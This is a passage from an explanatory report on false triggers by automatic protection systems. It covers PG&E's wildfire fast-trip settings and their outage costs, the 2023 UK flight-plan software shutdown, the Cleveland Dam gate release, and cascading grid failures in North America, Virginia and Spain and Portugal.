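**Unusual but harmless conditions** can cause a false detection even when the sensor is accurate. When a waterworks switches from river water to a borehole, conductivity can change within minutes although the water is safe. On a power line, heavy load can look like a distant fault. An investigator might classify a trip on heavy load as a wrong setting, since a better setting would have allowed for it. The categories therefore depend partly on what the investigator thinks the designer should have foreseen, and unusual conditions probably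 also caused some of the errors listed under settings.

**Maintenance work.** Texas RE separately tracks "as-left personnel errors", where staff leave equipment in the wrong state after working on it. This category was stable in 2025. Maintenance can also cause a false trigger while it is under way. If a technician lifts a conductivity sensor out of the water to clean it, the reading drops to almost zero. The utility can prevent the alarm by switching the detector off for an hour, but it will then miss any real event in that time. National Highways accepted the same trade-off on a larger scale when it switched off its radar during roadworks.

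These causes need different remedies, so a falling total is little help in telling which cause has become less common. Texas RE reports that owners have completed or begun corrective action for about 70% of the region's 2025 misoperations. An owner who does not know why a relay tripped can replace parts or monitor it, but cannot be confident that the problem is fixed.

Counts by category also leave out the sequence of events, which engineers need to recognise the same problem in their own equipment. A working group at NERC (2026) plans to start publishing annual reports by the end of 2026. The reports will examine individual misoperations in detail instead of tracking rates.

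## What does a wrong automatic action cost?

A wrong automatic action can do harm at once, and it can keep doing harm until people have put the network back into service:

cost = immediate harm + (harm per hour × hours until service returns)

A needless power cut does nearly all of its harm over the hours that follow, but a dam gate that opens by mistake can kill people within minutes, even if staff quickly close it again.

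PG&E's fast-trip settings are the best-documented case because they have cut power thousands of times and outsiders have studied the results. The settings do not rely on a trained model.

### Fewer fires

By PG&E's own evaluation, ignitions on lines with the settings were 65% lower in 2024 than the average for 2018–2020, before the settings existed. The figure covers only days when the risk of a destructive fire was elevated, and counts only "reportable" ignitions, those that spread more than a metre from their source.

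California's regulator approved an independent safety monitor for PG&E after the company's bankruptcy, and the consultancy Filsinger Energy Partners fills the role. Its *PG&E Independent Safety Monitor Status Update Report* (2026) gives the reduction as 65% in the summary and 69% in a later chapter. The monitor took both numbers from PG&E, so neither is an independent check.

Warner, Callaway and Fowlie (2025), of the University of California, Berkeley, made a separate estimate in *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs*. They trained a machine-learning model on ignitions from 2015 to 2019 to predict each line's daily fire risk, then used it to compare similar high-risk days before and after PG&E introduced the settings. Ignitions caused by vegetation touching a line were 82% lower with the settings on (95% confidence interval 67% to 90%).

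The two results are not directly comparable, because PG&E's figure covers every cause of ignition and the researchers' figure covers only vegetation. But vegetation contact in high-risk districts accounted for 98% of the 1.3 million acres burned by fires from PG&E's local distribution lines between 2015 and 2023.

The Berkeley estimate has weaknesses too. It relies on comparisons between different years, because PG&E turned the settings on across all its high-risk districts in 2022 and left no comparable lines without them that year. Its confidence interval also leaves out any error in the risk model. Even so, a reduction of well over half looks solid.

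PG&E is now testing whether even faster trips would prevent more fires. The CPUC says the settings cut power within a tenth of a second, but Filsinger Energy Partners give the usual time as nine cycles of the alternating current, or 0.15 seconds. A 2026 pilot on ten circuits reduces this to four cycles during extreme fire weather. PG&E says the change cuts the energy a fault releases by up to 55%. If the fault current is steady, the energy is proportional to the fault's duration, which gives a cut of 56% (author's calculation).

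The evidence behind the pilot is limited. In extreme fire weather between 2022 and 2025, PG&E counted 11 ignitions where the equipment had a built-in delay of more than 60 milliseconds and nine where the delay was shorter or zero. It is hard to tell how much the delay mattered without knowing how many miles of line had each delay. Faster trips can also cause more outages, so PG&E is adding sensors to the pilot circuits to help crews find faults sooner.

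### Longer outages, for several reasons

In 2015 the average PG&E customer spent 96 minutes without power. By 2024 this had risen to 276 minutes, and in 2025 it fell to 223.7, which still put PG&E in the worst quarter of American utilities. These figures include planned outages but exclude the worst storm days and interruptions of five minutes or less.

The settings explain only part of the rise. From 2017 PG&E moved money from reliability projects to wildfire prevention, and in 2018 it began shutting off lines before dangerous weather, which is a human decision. PG&E also told the Independent Safety Monitor in 2025 that about 41% of its distribution circuits were running in an abnormal state, such as with a switch stuck open. It had installed automatic restoration software on about 960 circuits but could use it on only 526, because equipment on the others needed repair. The company attributes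 the improvement in 2025 to milder weather and its own reliability work.

Fast-trip settings may account for roughly a third to two-fifths of the 180-minute rise in outage time per customer between 2015 and 2024 (author's calculation). Warner and colleagues put the outages from these settings at six to seven million customer-hours a year in 2022 and 2023. PG&E monitors about 5.7 million smart meters, so this is 63 to 74 minutes per customer. The true share is probably lower, since some of the faults behind these outages would have cut the power under ordinary settings too.

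The Independent Safety Monitor's figures for January to July allow a fairer comparison between years. The customer-hours are the author's calculation.

| January to July, lines with the settings on | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | 964 | 731 | 1,108 | 1,186 |
| Average customers per outage | 884 | 943 | 835 | 780 |
| Average minutes without power | 181 | 204 | 156 | 141 |
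| Customer-hours lost | 2.6 million | 2.3 million | 2.4 million | 2.2 million |
| Outages with no known cause | 44.5% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 32.5% |
| Reportable ignitions | 17 | 7 | 22 | 10 |

Outages rose by 23% between 2022 and 2025, partly because the fire season started early in 2025 and the settings were on for longer. Yet customers went without power for 15% fewer hours in total. PG&E reduced the harm from each trip by restoring power sooner and by adding switches that confine an outage to a shorter stretch of line.

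The falling share of unknown causes is less informative. PG&E started matching outages to records of lightning strikes. Since May 2024, its crews have also had to test the line at the switching location, so that they notice and report when their own work has tripped it. Both changes move outages out of the "unknown" row without making any trip more accurate.

### What one outage costs

Warner and colleagues assign a value to each unit of electricity that customers do not receive. Multiplying that value by each group's typical hourly use gives a loss per hour. The last two columns are the author's calculations from their central assumptions.

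| Customers | Share of outage hours | Loss per customer-hour | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary homes | 85% | $2.40 | 15% |
| Homes with electrically powered medical devices | 5% | $80 | 29% |
| Small businesses | 9% | $47.50 | 31% |
| Medium and large businesses | 1% | $345 | 25% |

Ordinary homes have most of the outage hours but little of the estimated loss. Households with medical devices have only one in twenty of the hours but almost a third of the loss. PG&E gives some customers batteries (1,446 in 2024). On these assumptions, a battery does far more good in a home with a medical device than in an ordinary one.

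The average cost across all groups is about $14 per customer-hour. The average outage in early 2025 cut off 780 customers for 141 minutes, so it cost them about $25,000 (author's calculation). PG&E spent about $150 million on the fast-trip programme in 2022, more than the customers' losses that year on the same assumptions.

PG&E appears to value its customers' time much more highly. It says its line sensors and smart meters saved 12 million customer-minutes in 2025, a benefit of $37.6 million, which works out at $188 per customer-hour. At that value, the same outage cost customers about $345,000, nearly 14 times as much (author's calculation). Warner and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed figure, but they varied their values by only a third in either direction.

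The disagreement affects whether the settings are worth having. In the first seven months of 2024, lines with the settings on had 22 reportable ignitions. If the settings prevented 65% of ignitions, there would have been about 63 without them, so they prevented about 41, or one for every 27 outages. For each prevented ignition, customers lost about $0.8 million at the researchers' value and $11 million at PG&E's (author's calculations).

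PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019 with $30 billion in wildfire liabilities. Dividing that by the 4,266 ignitions it recorded between 2015 and 2023 gives about $7 million per ignition (author's calculation). The settings therefore pass easily at the lower value but look doubtful at the higher one.

The second comparison probably makes the settings look worse than they are. They are on mainly when and where a fire would spread, so the ignitions they prevent are more dangerous than average. The calculation also includes outages that would have happened without them. On the other hand, it applies PG&E's 65% figure to every day the settings were on, although the company claims it only for the riskier days.

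The losses are also uneven, which an average doesn't show. Only 4.5% of PG&E's ignitions led to fires larger than 10 acres, and the 2018 Camp Fire alone accounts for two-thirds of the buildings lost in the period that Warner and colleagues studied. Preventing one large fire could therefore save more than decades of outages cost, while preventing hundreds of small fires might not save enough to justify the settings.

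PG&E's second, less disruptive type of trip offers a rough check. Its downed-conductor detection looks for the faint electrical signs of a wire lying on the ground. It caused 217 outages in 2025, and after patrols and investigations PG&E judged that 45 of them, about one in five, had probably prevented an ignition. This is a much better ratio than one in 27, but it depends on the company's judgement of what would have happened otherwise.

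### The alternative is to bury the lines

A buried line cannot start a fire when a branch falls, and it needs no sensitive settings. But burying a line costs about $3 million a mile. PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of line, which would replace about 8,000 miles of overhead line because underground routes are longer.

Warner and colleagues estimate that fast-trip settings, combined with shutting off lines in advance on the worst days, would save as many buildings as the plan to bury lines for about $30 billion less, even after accounting for the extra outages. The settings are not a complete substitute for burying lines, because they don't prevent an estimated 18% of vegetation-caused ignitions on high-risk days.

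The saving depends heavily on the cost assigned to an hour without power. At the researchers' values, six to seven million customer-hours of fast-trip outages cost $83 million to $96 million a year. At PG&E's value of $188 per customer-hour, they cost $1.1 billion to $1.3 billion. Over the 40-year life of a buried line, at the researchers' discount rate of 2.5%, the difference is $26 billion to $31 billion, about as much as the whole saving (author's calculations). Burying 8,000 of the 25,000 high-risk miles would prevent only some of these outages, so the saving would be a good deal smaller but would not disappear. A fair comparison should test a much wider range of values than a third either way.

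The choice also affects who pays and who loses power. Burying lines raises everyone's bills, and PG&E earns a regulated return on the capital. Fast-trip settings cause outages for customers on the high-risk lines, but the reduction in fires also benefits neighbouring towns and PG&E's shareholders, who would otherwise face the liabilities. A utility therefore has a financial reason to prefer burying lines, even where the settings are cheaper for its customers.

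### Why the reset is slow, and what happens when it fails

The breaker opens in 0.15 seconds or less, but customers waited an average of 137 minutes for power to return in 2025. Most of that wait is for people to respond and patrol the line, because closing the breaker while a branch is touching the line can start a fire.

Patrols sometimes miss the cause of a fault. The Independent Safety Monitor describes one case in which fog hid a piece of tree bark on the line, and another in which an engineer chose a patrol route that did not include the fault. In both, the crew restored power and a fire started. PG&E had two ignitions of this kind in 2021, six in both 2022 and 2023, seven in 2024 and nine by the middle of 2025. The numbers are small, and the settings covered only part of the network in 2021, but ignitions are increasing while restoration is getting faster.

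No evidence links the two trends directly. But the monitor recognizes that pressure to improve reliability could encourage crews to shorten or skip patrols, so it reviews some of the fastest restorations. In about 20 cases, the crews appeared to have followed the rules.

PG&E has found one safer way to save time. It normally decides once a day where the settings should be on, so a line can stay under dry-weather rules for hours after it has rained. In a 2025 trial, crews in three divisions could check the current weather and, if the danger had passed, try restoring power without a patrol. This worked 11 times, with power back within five minutes in two cases and after an average of 21 minutes in the other nine. Crews skip the patrol only where the fire risk has fallen, which is also where a mistake would do the least damage. Eleven successes are too few to show how often the method would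 go wrong.

A hardware fault had the opposite effect at PG&E, adding a manual step after every automatic trip. In December 2024 a supplier told PG&E that a bad diode could make some of its line reclosers, which are pole-mounted breakers, open or close without a command. PG&E had recorded six such operations since 2022 and suspected water was the cause. About 2,600 controllers of this type were in service. Until it replaced the circuit boards, PG&E required a worker to go to the recloser and open it by hand after each trip, in case it closed by itself onto a fault.

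### A flight plan that stopped the system

On 28 August 2023 the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control shut itself down. It followed fixed rules and used no trained model. Although it moved no physical equipment, its shutdown forced aircraft to stay on the ground.

*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel for the Civil Aviation Authority, traces the failure to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The airline's flight plan was valid. Before the plan reached the UK, a European system added waypoints, which are named positions along the route. The UK software then looked for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace, and accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan.

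The software correctly rejected two candidates that the European system had added. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software treated them as the same place and concluded that the flight would leave the UK before entering it.

The software was programmed to disconnect itself when it received data this implausible, so that it could not pass corrupt information to controllers. A backup system took over and received the same plan. Because it ran the same logic, it made the same error and disconnected too. Both were off about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

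By the definition used for relays, this was a false trigger. The software was there to catch corrupt data, and the data were sound.

Staff could still enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, but on a busy day the software handled about 800 an hour. Each hour without it left about 740 plans unprocessed, which would take more than 12 hours to enter by hand (author's calculation). Air traffic managers therefore had to limit departures.

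Repairs also started slowly, although the shutdown itself had taken only about 20 seconds. According to Newswav, a junior engineer on site began checks immediately, but 34 minutes passed before anybody contacted a more senior engineer, and staff then could not readily verify that engineer's login details.

The CAA estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people, many of them for several days. Aviation News reports that about 300,000 had their flights cancelled, 95,000 were delayed by more than three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. The total cost was probably between £75 million and £100 million. Airlines lost about £65 million of this, and passengers, airports, tour operators and insurers bore the rest. The passengers' share is the least certain because the airlines, which held their contact details, declined to help the panel survey them.

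If the software had set this plan aside for a person and carried on, the false trigger would have taken up about seven minutes of one staff member's time. The manual terminals existed to correct the few plans that the software rejected in normal operation. Seven terminals handling 60 plans an hour between them take about seven minutes over each plan (author's calculation).

The designers had a reason for a stronger response, since a program that produces an impossible route might have a fault that affects other routes. But a sensible rule could distinguish one bad plan from a run of them. As an immediate, narrow fix, the operator added filters upstream to keep the same combination of circumstances from reaching the software again.

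### A dam gate that opened

Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, Canada, holds back a drinking-water reservoir. Its main gate is a hollow steel drum 21 metres wide that floats on water in a chamber beneath it. When the chamber drains, the gate sinks and the reservoir spills over it. In 2020 an automatic controller raised and lowered the gate to keep the reservoir level or the river flow steady.

On the afternoon of 1 October 2020, the gate sank without warning during maintenance on the dam. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, which the dam owner's staff reviewed, the flow in the river below rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and the water level from 1.8 to 4 metres. A witness said most of the rise took three minutes. The water swept away at least five people and killed two, a father and son.

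In a preliminary finding, Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor. It later dismissed three employees. According to emails obtained by the journalist Bob Mackin, workers had locked the gate during the maintenance, and it re-engaged at 1:21 p.m., shortly before the release.

The controller apparently ran its program as written, and the program was wrong. The event therefore doesn't fit very well as a case of either a faulty sensor or a misread one, and checking the sensor readings more carefully would not have helped.

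Staff stopped the flow by raising the gate manually (Daily Hive, 2020). The reset time in the cost formula hardly mattered for the people in the canyon. They had only a few minutes to get out, and parts of the river have near-vertical walls. A faster reset could have saved someone only if it had worked within those minutes.

A slower gate or an earlier warning might have helped. The owner had reason to consider both, because the gate had sunk unexpectedly in 2001, trapping four fishermen, and again in 2002. The owner replaced the mechanical controls with an automatic electronic system after the first event, and added alarms for its own staff and a gauge downstream after the second. It considered a public warning system but decided against one because of technical difficulties. It installed interim public alarms and an emergency override for the gate in spring 2021.

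The people harmed had no part in operating the dam and, unlike an electricity customer with a backup battery, no practical way to prepare. The gate moved almost continuously in the wet season, so the utility could treat its movements as routine, even though each large one endangered anyone standing on a sandbar.

### When stopping is not safe

Stopping usually makes a train safe, but it works less well when other people depend on the thing that stops.

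A power cut lowers the risk of fire but creates other risks. Filsinger Energy Partners list people who rely on medical equipment, homes that pump water from wells, hospitals, emergency services and communications among those it can harm. Hot, dry weather makes this conflict worse, because sparks are most dangerous when people most need air conditioning. The CPUC's rules for the settings must therefore account for the dangers of an outage, even though an open breaker is the safe state for the line.

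Air traffic control can stop only some of its traffic. The limits on departures applied to flights from Europe and nearby regions, but could not hold back aircraft already over the Atlantic. Controllers still needed flight plans for these aircraft, so staff had to enter plans by hand. The panel found no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure, but the shutdown was safe only because people kept a small part of the service running.

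A dam gate has no position that is always safe. After the release, staff locked the Cleveland Dam gate for the early part of the investigation. When forecasters then predicted heavy rain, North Shore News reported that the authority would have to reopen the gate within days to keep the lake and river at safe levels, and that it was adding staff to watch while it did so. A closed gate protects people in the canyon on a dry day, but leaving it closed through a storm would let the lake rise. The controller has to open the gate, and the danger depends on how fast it does so and whether anybody is downstream.

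## How can automatic actions spread a local fault across a whole network?

A local fault can spread when many devices apply similar rules to the same disturbance. Each device disconnects to protect its own equipment, and together the disconnections make the disturbance worse for everything still connected. This can happen even when each action is small, and every device may be working as its owner intended.

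### Why similar rules are dangerous

Suppose 60 data centres in one district draw 25 megawatts (MW) each. Whenever a fault briefly lowers the grid's voltage, each site has a 1% chance of switching to its own backup power, so the grid loses an average of 15 MW of demand per fault. If the sites respond independently, five or more will switch together in fewer than one fault in 2,000. But if they all have the same equipment with the same settings, they will all switch together or not at all, and one fault in a hundred will remove 1,500 MW of demand at once (author's calculation).

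The error rate per site is 1% in both cases, so statistics that count errors device by device, such as the misoperation rate, cannot show how likely devices are to act together.

Devices can also set each other off. Suppose that on some network the loss of 100 MW of generation raises the voltage by 1 kilovolt (kV), and each extra kilovolt pushes another 50 MW of plants past the voltage at which they disconnect. An initial loss of 100 MW then leads to a loss of 50, then 25, and so on, and the total approaches 200 MW. If each extra kilovolt pushes 150 MW past the limit instead, the next losses are 150 and 225 MW, and they keep growing until no plants are left. In general,

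total loss = initial loss ÷ (1 − g)

where g is the further loss that each lost megawatt causes. The formula holds only while g is below 1. At 1 or above, the cascade does not stop by itself.

If 1,500 MW of plants have voltage limits spread evenly over 30 kV, each extra kilovolt in that range trips 50 MW. Spreading the same plants' limits evenly over only 10 kV raises that to 150 MW. Real networks are more complicated, because voltage differs from place to place and some equipment pushes it back down.

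Four power failures followed this pattern, although the devices went wrong in different ways. All of the devices ran on fixed logic.

| Event | What the devices measured | What they treated it as | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | High current and low voltage | A distant short circuit | Lines were overloaded but had no fault |
| California, 2016 | A distorted voltage wave | A frequency below 57 hertz | The frequency never fell below 59.867 hertz |
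| Virginia, 2024 | Three voltage dips within a minute | An unreliable supply | Breakers kept reconnecting one faulty line |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | High voltage | A danger to equipment, in some cases below the required limit | Voltage was high, and each disconnection raised it further |

### 2003: overloads that looked like short circuits

As the earlier relay example showed, zone 3 of a distance relay can trip on heavy load at low voltage. Suppose three parallel lines like the one in that example carry 600 amps each, and a tree falls on one of them. The other two now carry 900 amps each, which puts both inside zone 3 if the voltage also sags to 70,000 volts. Both then trip, and the district loses all three lines (author's calculation).

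At 4:05:57 p.m. on 14 August 2003, a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis–Star line in Ohio. The line had no fault but was carrying more than its emergency rating. Within five minutes another 13 important lines tripped in the same way. On some of these, engineers had set zone 2 relays to reach as far as zone 3, with no added delay. Each trip moved more power onto the remaining lines. By 4:13 more than 500 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down, and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

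Every one of these relays operated according to its settings. They were still false triggers, because the lines had no faults.

An overloaded line can take a long time to heat up and sag until it touches something. One Ohio line had lasted 20 minutes at 160% to 180% of its normal rating that afternoon. Investigators thought that without the zone 3 trips, other lines might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to notice the problem and disconnect some customers. They concluded that the relays spread the blackout much further and faster but did not cause it.

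Operators might not have used the extra time well. Lines in north-eastern Ohio had been failing since 3:05 p.m., an hour before Sammis–Star tripped, and several had touched untrimmed trees. People had already missed earlier chances to intervene when the relays removed the last one. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* lists inadequate training, poor communication and operators' inability to visualise events on the system among the common causes of large blackouts.

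Other automatic actions limited the damage. Most of New England kept its power after it separated from the failing area, partly because automatic load shedding, the deliberate disconnection of customers, helped steady the frequency. Around Cleveland, load shedding disconnected about 1,750 MW of demand, too little to stop the frequency from falling. North-eastern Ohio had no automatic load shedding for low voltage. The investigators' modelling suggests that such a scheme might have reduced or prevented the overloads that spread the blackout.

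Overloads can still build up this way. In July 2025, a broken wire tripped a 400 kV line in the Czech Republic. A couple of minutes later, an unexpected drop in generation led to growing overloads elsewhere, according to *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators.

### 2016: a frequency that never occurred

Solar panels produce direct current, and devices called inverters convert it to alternating current in step with the grid. To stay in step, an inverter continuously measures the grid's frequency, which in North America should be 60 hertz.

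On 16 August 2016 a wildfire in southern California caused 15 faults on high-voltage lines. One, at 11:45 a.m., lasted about 0.04 seconds before breakers cleared it. It did not cut off any solar farm, yet solar output fell by 1,178 MW. NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) attributes about 700 MW of this, a little under 60%, to inverters that misread the frequency. About 450 MW came from inverters that paused because the voltage was low, and about 100 MW from a protective trip that manufacturers had not yet explained. These figures are rounded and add up to slightly more than the total.

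The misreading arose because a short circuit can suddenly shift the voltage wave forwards or backwards. In 10 milliseconds, the wave moves through 216 degrees of its cycle at 60 hertz and about 205 degrees at 57 hertz. A fault that sets the wave back by 11 degrees during a 10-millisecond measurement therefore gives a calculated frequency of about 57 hertz, even though every generator on the grid is still turning at normal speed (author's calculation). The affected inverters tripped after 10 milliseconds at or below 57 hertz.

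Manufacturers confirmed the explanation by playing recordings of the fault into their inverters. One inverter model calculated a frequency very close to its 57-hertz trip setting.

The setting came from a misunderstanding of a NERC reliability standard, which contained a table with the words "instantaneous trip" beside 57 hertz. The standard required plants to stay connected at frequencies closer to normal. Beyond that range, plants could disconnect if they needed to protect themselves, but manufacturers thought plants had to disconnect at once, and so the same fault ended up in many solar farms.

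The manufacturer and the California grid operator agreed that the inverters should wait five seconds before tripping on low frequency and two seconds on high frequency. The line faults that day all lasted less than 0.06 seconds, so a distortion that brief would end long before either timer ran out. They also agreed to cut the time before a tripped inverter restarts from about five minutes to 150 seconds.

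This did not solve the problem of inverters that pause at low voltage. They measured the voltage correctly and stopped supplying current when it fell below 90% of normal, as their settings required. In simulations, a single fault could push the voltage below that level at about 7,200 MW of inverters. NERC recommended that they return to full output within five seconds. Keeping them running through the dip would be harder, because one manufacturer said 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement.

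Large losses of solar power continued after the frequency setting was corrected, because inverters could still respond together in other ways. In May 2021 a fault in Texas, which breakers cleared normally, reduced solar output by more than 1,100 MW at sites up to 200 miles away (NERC, 2021). Another widespread loss followed in Utah in April 2023 (NERC, *2023 Southwest UT Disturbance Report*).

### 2024: data centres that counted to three

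Data centres have batteries that take over within a fraction of a second when the grid's voltage drops. The load usually returns to the grid once the voltage recovers, but some data centres also count the dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, the site switches to its backup system and stays there until a person reconnects it. The designers presumably took repeated dips as a sign that the supply was about to fail.

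However, the grid can produce repeated voltage dips by design, because breakers often reconnect a line automatically after a fault. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a piece of lightning protection failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia and left a permanent fault. The breakers at each end made three attempts to reconnect the line. This caused six dips in 82 seconds, each lasting 0.07 seconds or less, according to NERC's *Incident Review*.

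About 1,260 MW of data-centre load disconnected from the grid at the third dip, 16 seconds after the first, and stayed off for hours. The total loss of about 1,500 MW was spread over roughly 60 connection points, none of which lost more than 85 MW (Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*). A grid operator who considered only the loss of its largest single customer would have expected less than a tenth of that total.

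Losing customers raises the frequency, because generators are suddenly producing too much, and it also raises the voltage. The frequency reached only 60.047 hertz and the voltage 107% of normal. Operators lowered the voltage by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise it.

The counters correctly counted real dips, but it was a mistake to treat those dips as a sign of a failing supply. A slightly different rule would have avoided the transfer. A counter set to five dips in a minute would not have triggered, because no 60-second period contained more than four, and neither would one set to three dips in 15 seconds (author's calculations). But the data centres' engineers would have needed to know the breakers' timing to choose either rule.

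In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary, Shalin Savalia, who designs data-centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, blames this lack of coordination. He argues that the industry copied its designs from campus to campus, so the sites tripped together. He wants data centres to stop using counters that keep them off the grid for hours, and utilities to publish how their breakers reconnect.

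Savalia notes that switching to batteries costs nothing, while losing power to a rack of computers is very expensive. In the earlier decision rule, C, the cost of acting on a false trigger, is therefore close to zero for the owner, so acting at once is the owner's right choice even if almost every trigger is false. The grid bears the cost of the false triggers, and this cost grows with the number of sites that disconnect at the same time.

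### 2026: the same problem, more than twice as large

In February 2025 another group of Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid. PJM, the regional grid operator, puts the lost demand at about 1,500 MW, but Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says* cites a figure of 1,800 MW from NERC's chief engineer.

On 22 July 2026 a wire pulled loose on another 230 kV line in northern Virginia, apparently because incorrectly tightened bolts had made the joint overheat. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) puts the resulting loss of demand at about 3,800 MW, the largest PJM has experienced. Dominion, the local utility, calculates that demand in its area fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW within a minute, which is a drop of 22% (author's calculation).

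The load disconnected in two waves. The first, of 2,970 MW, followed the fault and the early attempts to reconnect the line. Losing that load raised the voltage, and PJM says the high voltage caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect about a minute later. The two waves add up to more than PJM's total, possibly because some load had already returned.

If PJM's explanation is right, each megawatt lost in the first wave led to the loss of about another 0.37 MW (author's calculation). That is a rough value of g for this event, well below the level at which a cascade continues indefinitely. The value could rise as more data centres open with the same settings.

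The dips may have triggered the counting schemes again. Breakers tried to reconnect the line about 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the fault, almost exactly the same timing as in 2024 (author's calculation from the two timelines). In their preliminary findings, PJM and Dominion blamed the sites' general sensitivity to voltage.

The sites returned to the grid faster this time, within 30 minutes, and no customers had to be disconnected to protect it. Because the line's protection worked correctly throughout, the event will not count as a misoperation, although it was the largest of its kind in PJM's history.

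Regulators have started to require "ride-through", which means staying connected during a brief disturbance. Texas introduced ride-through rules for large electronic loads on 1 August 2026. Six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had ordered NERC to submit standards for computing loads by the end of the year. But PJM does not expect minimum ride-through requirements until 2027, because the first set of standards will not include them.

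### 2025: the blackout in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, a cascade of high-voltage trips blacked out mainland Spain and Portugal. The weaknesses behind it had built up over time, but the final sequence took less than 90 seconds.

To keep voltage down, a grid needs equipment that absorbs reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that maintains electric and magnetic fields without doing useful work. Many generators absorb it while they run. So do shunt reactors, large coils that operators can connect when the voltage is high. Lightly loaded lines supply reactive power, which raises the voltage.

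In the half hour before the collapse, grid operators in Spain and France had dealt with two episodes of oscillations, in which power swings back and forth across the network. They reduced exports and reconnected lines. This stopped the oscillations, but it left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* describe what came next:

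| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising at many points as large solar and wind plants reduce output |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips on high voltage, disconnecting 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
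| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The last link, a direct-current line to France, disconnects |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds. Most Spanish solar and wind plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of voltage, so they absorbed less when they produced less and none when they disconnected. Each loss therefore raised the voltage at the plants still connected.

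Some plants should have stayed connected longer. The panel found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the system. According to Power Magazine, some plants were set to disconnect at a lower voltage than required, and some tripped without a delay to let a brief spike pass. Agora Energiewende reports that the settings of conventional plants contributed, as well as those of solar and wind plants.

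T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of these trips, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from wrong settings. Even plants with correct settings had little voltage margin. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, while plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. That left a margin of zero or 5 kV, compared with 15 or 20 kV under the 420 kV limit used elsewhere in Europe (author's calculation).

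Rooftop solar added to the problem. Data from two inverter manufacturers showed that small systems tripped as the voltage rose. Houses that had been using their own solar power then drew power from the grid instead. Grid operators could neither see nor control most of these systems.

### Why load shedding did not help

Both countries had automatic load shedding, and it worked as designed. It disconnects customers when the frequency falls, which normally means that there is too little generation. Here the frequency fell only after high voltage had already disconnected many plants, so the load shedding came late. Disconnecting customers also tends to raise voltage, as happened when the data centres in Virginia disconnected, so load shedding could worsen the high voltage that was disconnecting the plants.

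The panel found in simulations that more large spinning generators, which slow down changes in frequency, would not have prevented the collapse. Spain and Portugal would still have fallen out of step with the rest of the European grid. More capacity to absorb reactive power, however, could have prevented the cascade.

Three weeks later, high voltage caused another blackout, in North Macedonia. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the operator had been running its network above the 420 kV limit, and every transformer between the 400 kV and 110 kV networks tripped. Having several transformers gives a network spare capacity if one fails, but not if the same high voltage trips them all.

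### Slow people and badly set machines

Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but operators had to connect them by hand. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. Operators had disconnected some of the others minutes earlier, when the oscillations pushed the voltage too low. To reconnect them, operators had to choose which ones to use and then switch them on. The first large trip came 57 seconds after the voltage started to rise, and the lines to France opened 24 seconds after that.

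Such switching can take minutes. In Virginia in July 2026, Dominion connected its first reactor about two and a half minutes after the first wave of data centres disconnected (author's calculation). That was soon enough there, but at the same pace the Spanish reactors would have been connected more than a minute after the lines to France opened.

The blackout therefore does not show whether people or machines are safer. Automatic switching of the reactors might have kept the voltage from reaching the plants' trip settings, but operators might also have had time to switch them on if the plants had stayed connected for longer. The panel found no single cause, and according to Power Magazine's summary, none of the factors alone would have brought the system down.

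The parties emphasise different factors. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, attributes the blackout to cumulative circumstances that went far beyond the loss of one major component, which grids must normally withstand. It denied any wrongdoing after the panel's report (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*). Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, said some generators disconnected before the voltage had passed the legal thresholds (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). In its report, her government also criticised how the system's voltage had been managed. These accounts are compatible because the voltage depended on both the grid operator and the generators.

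### Preventing devices from acting together

The panel recommends automatic control of the reactors, which would remove the delay. But if the reactors all switched on at the same voltage, they could create a similar problem by pushing the voltage too low and then all switching off again. Giving each reactor a slightly different threshold or delay would avoid this.

The panel recommends checking generators' protection settings and having plants respond to the voltage itself instead of absorbing a fixed proportion of reactive power. A plant that absorbs more reactive power as the voltage rises reduces g, because it counteracts the voltage rise caused by nearby plants disconnecting.

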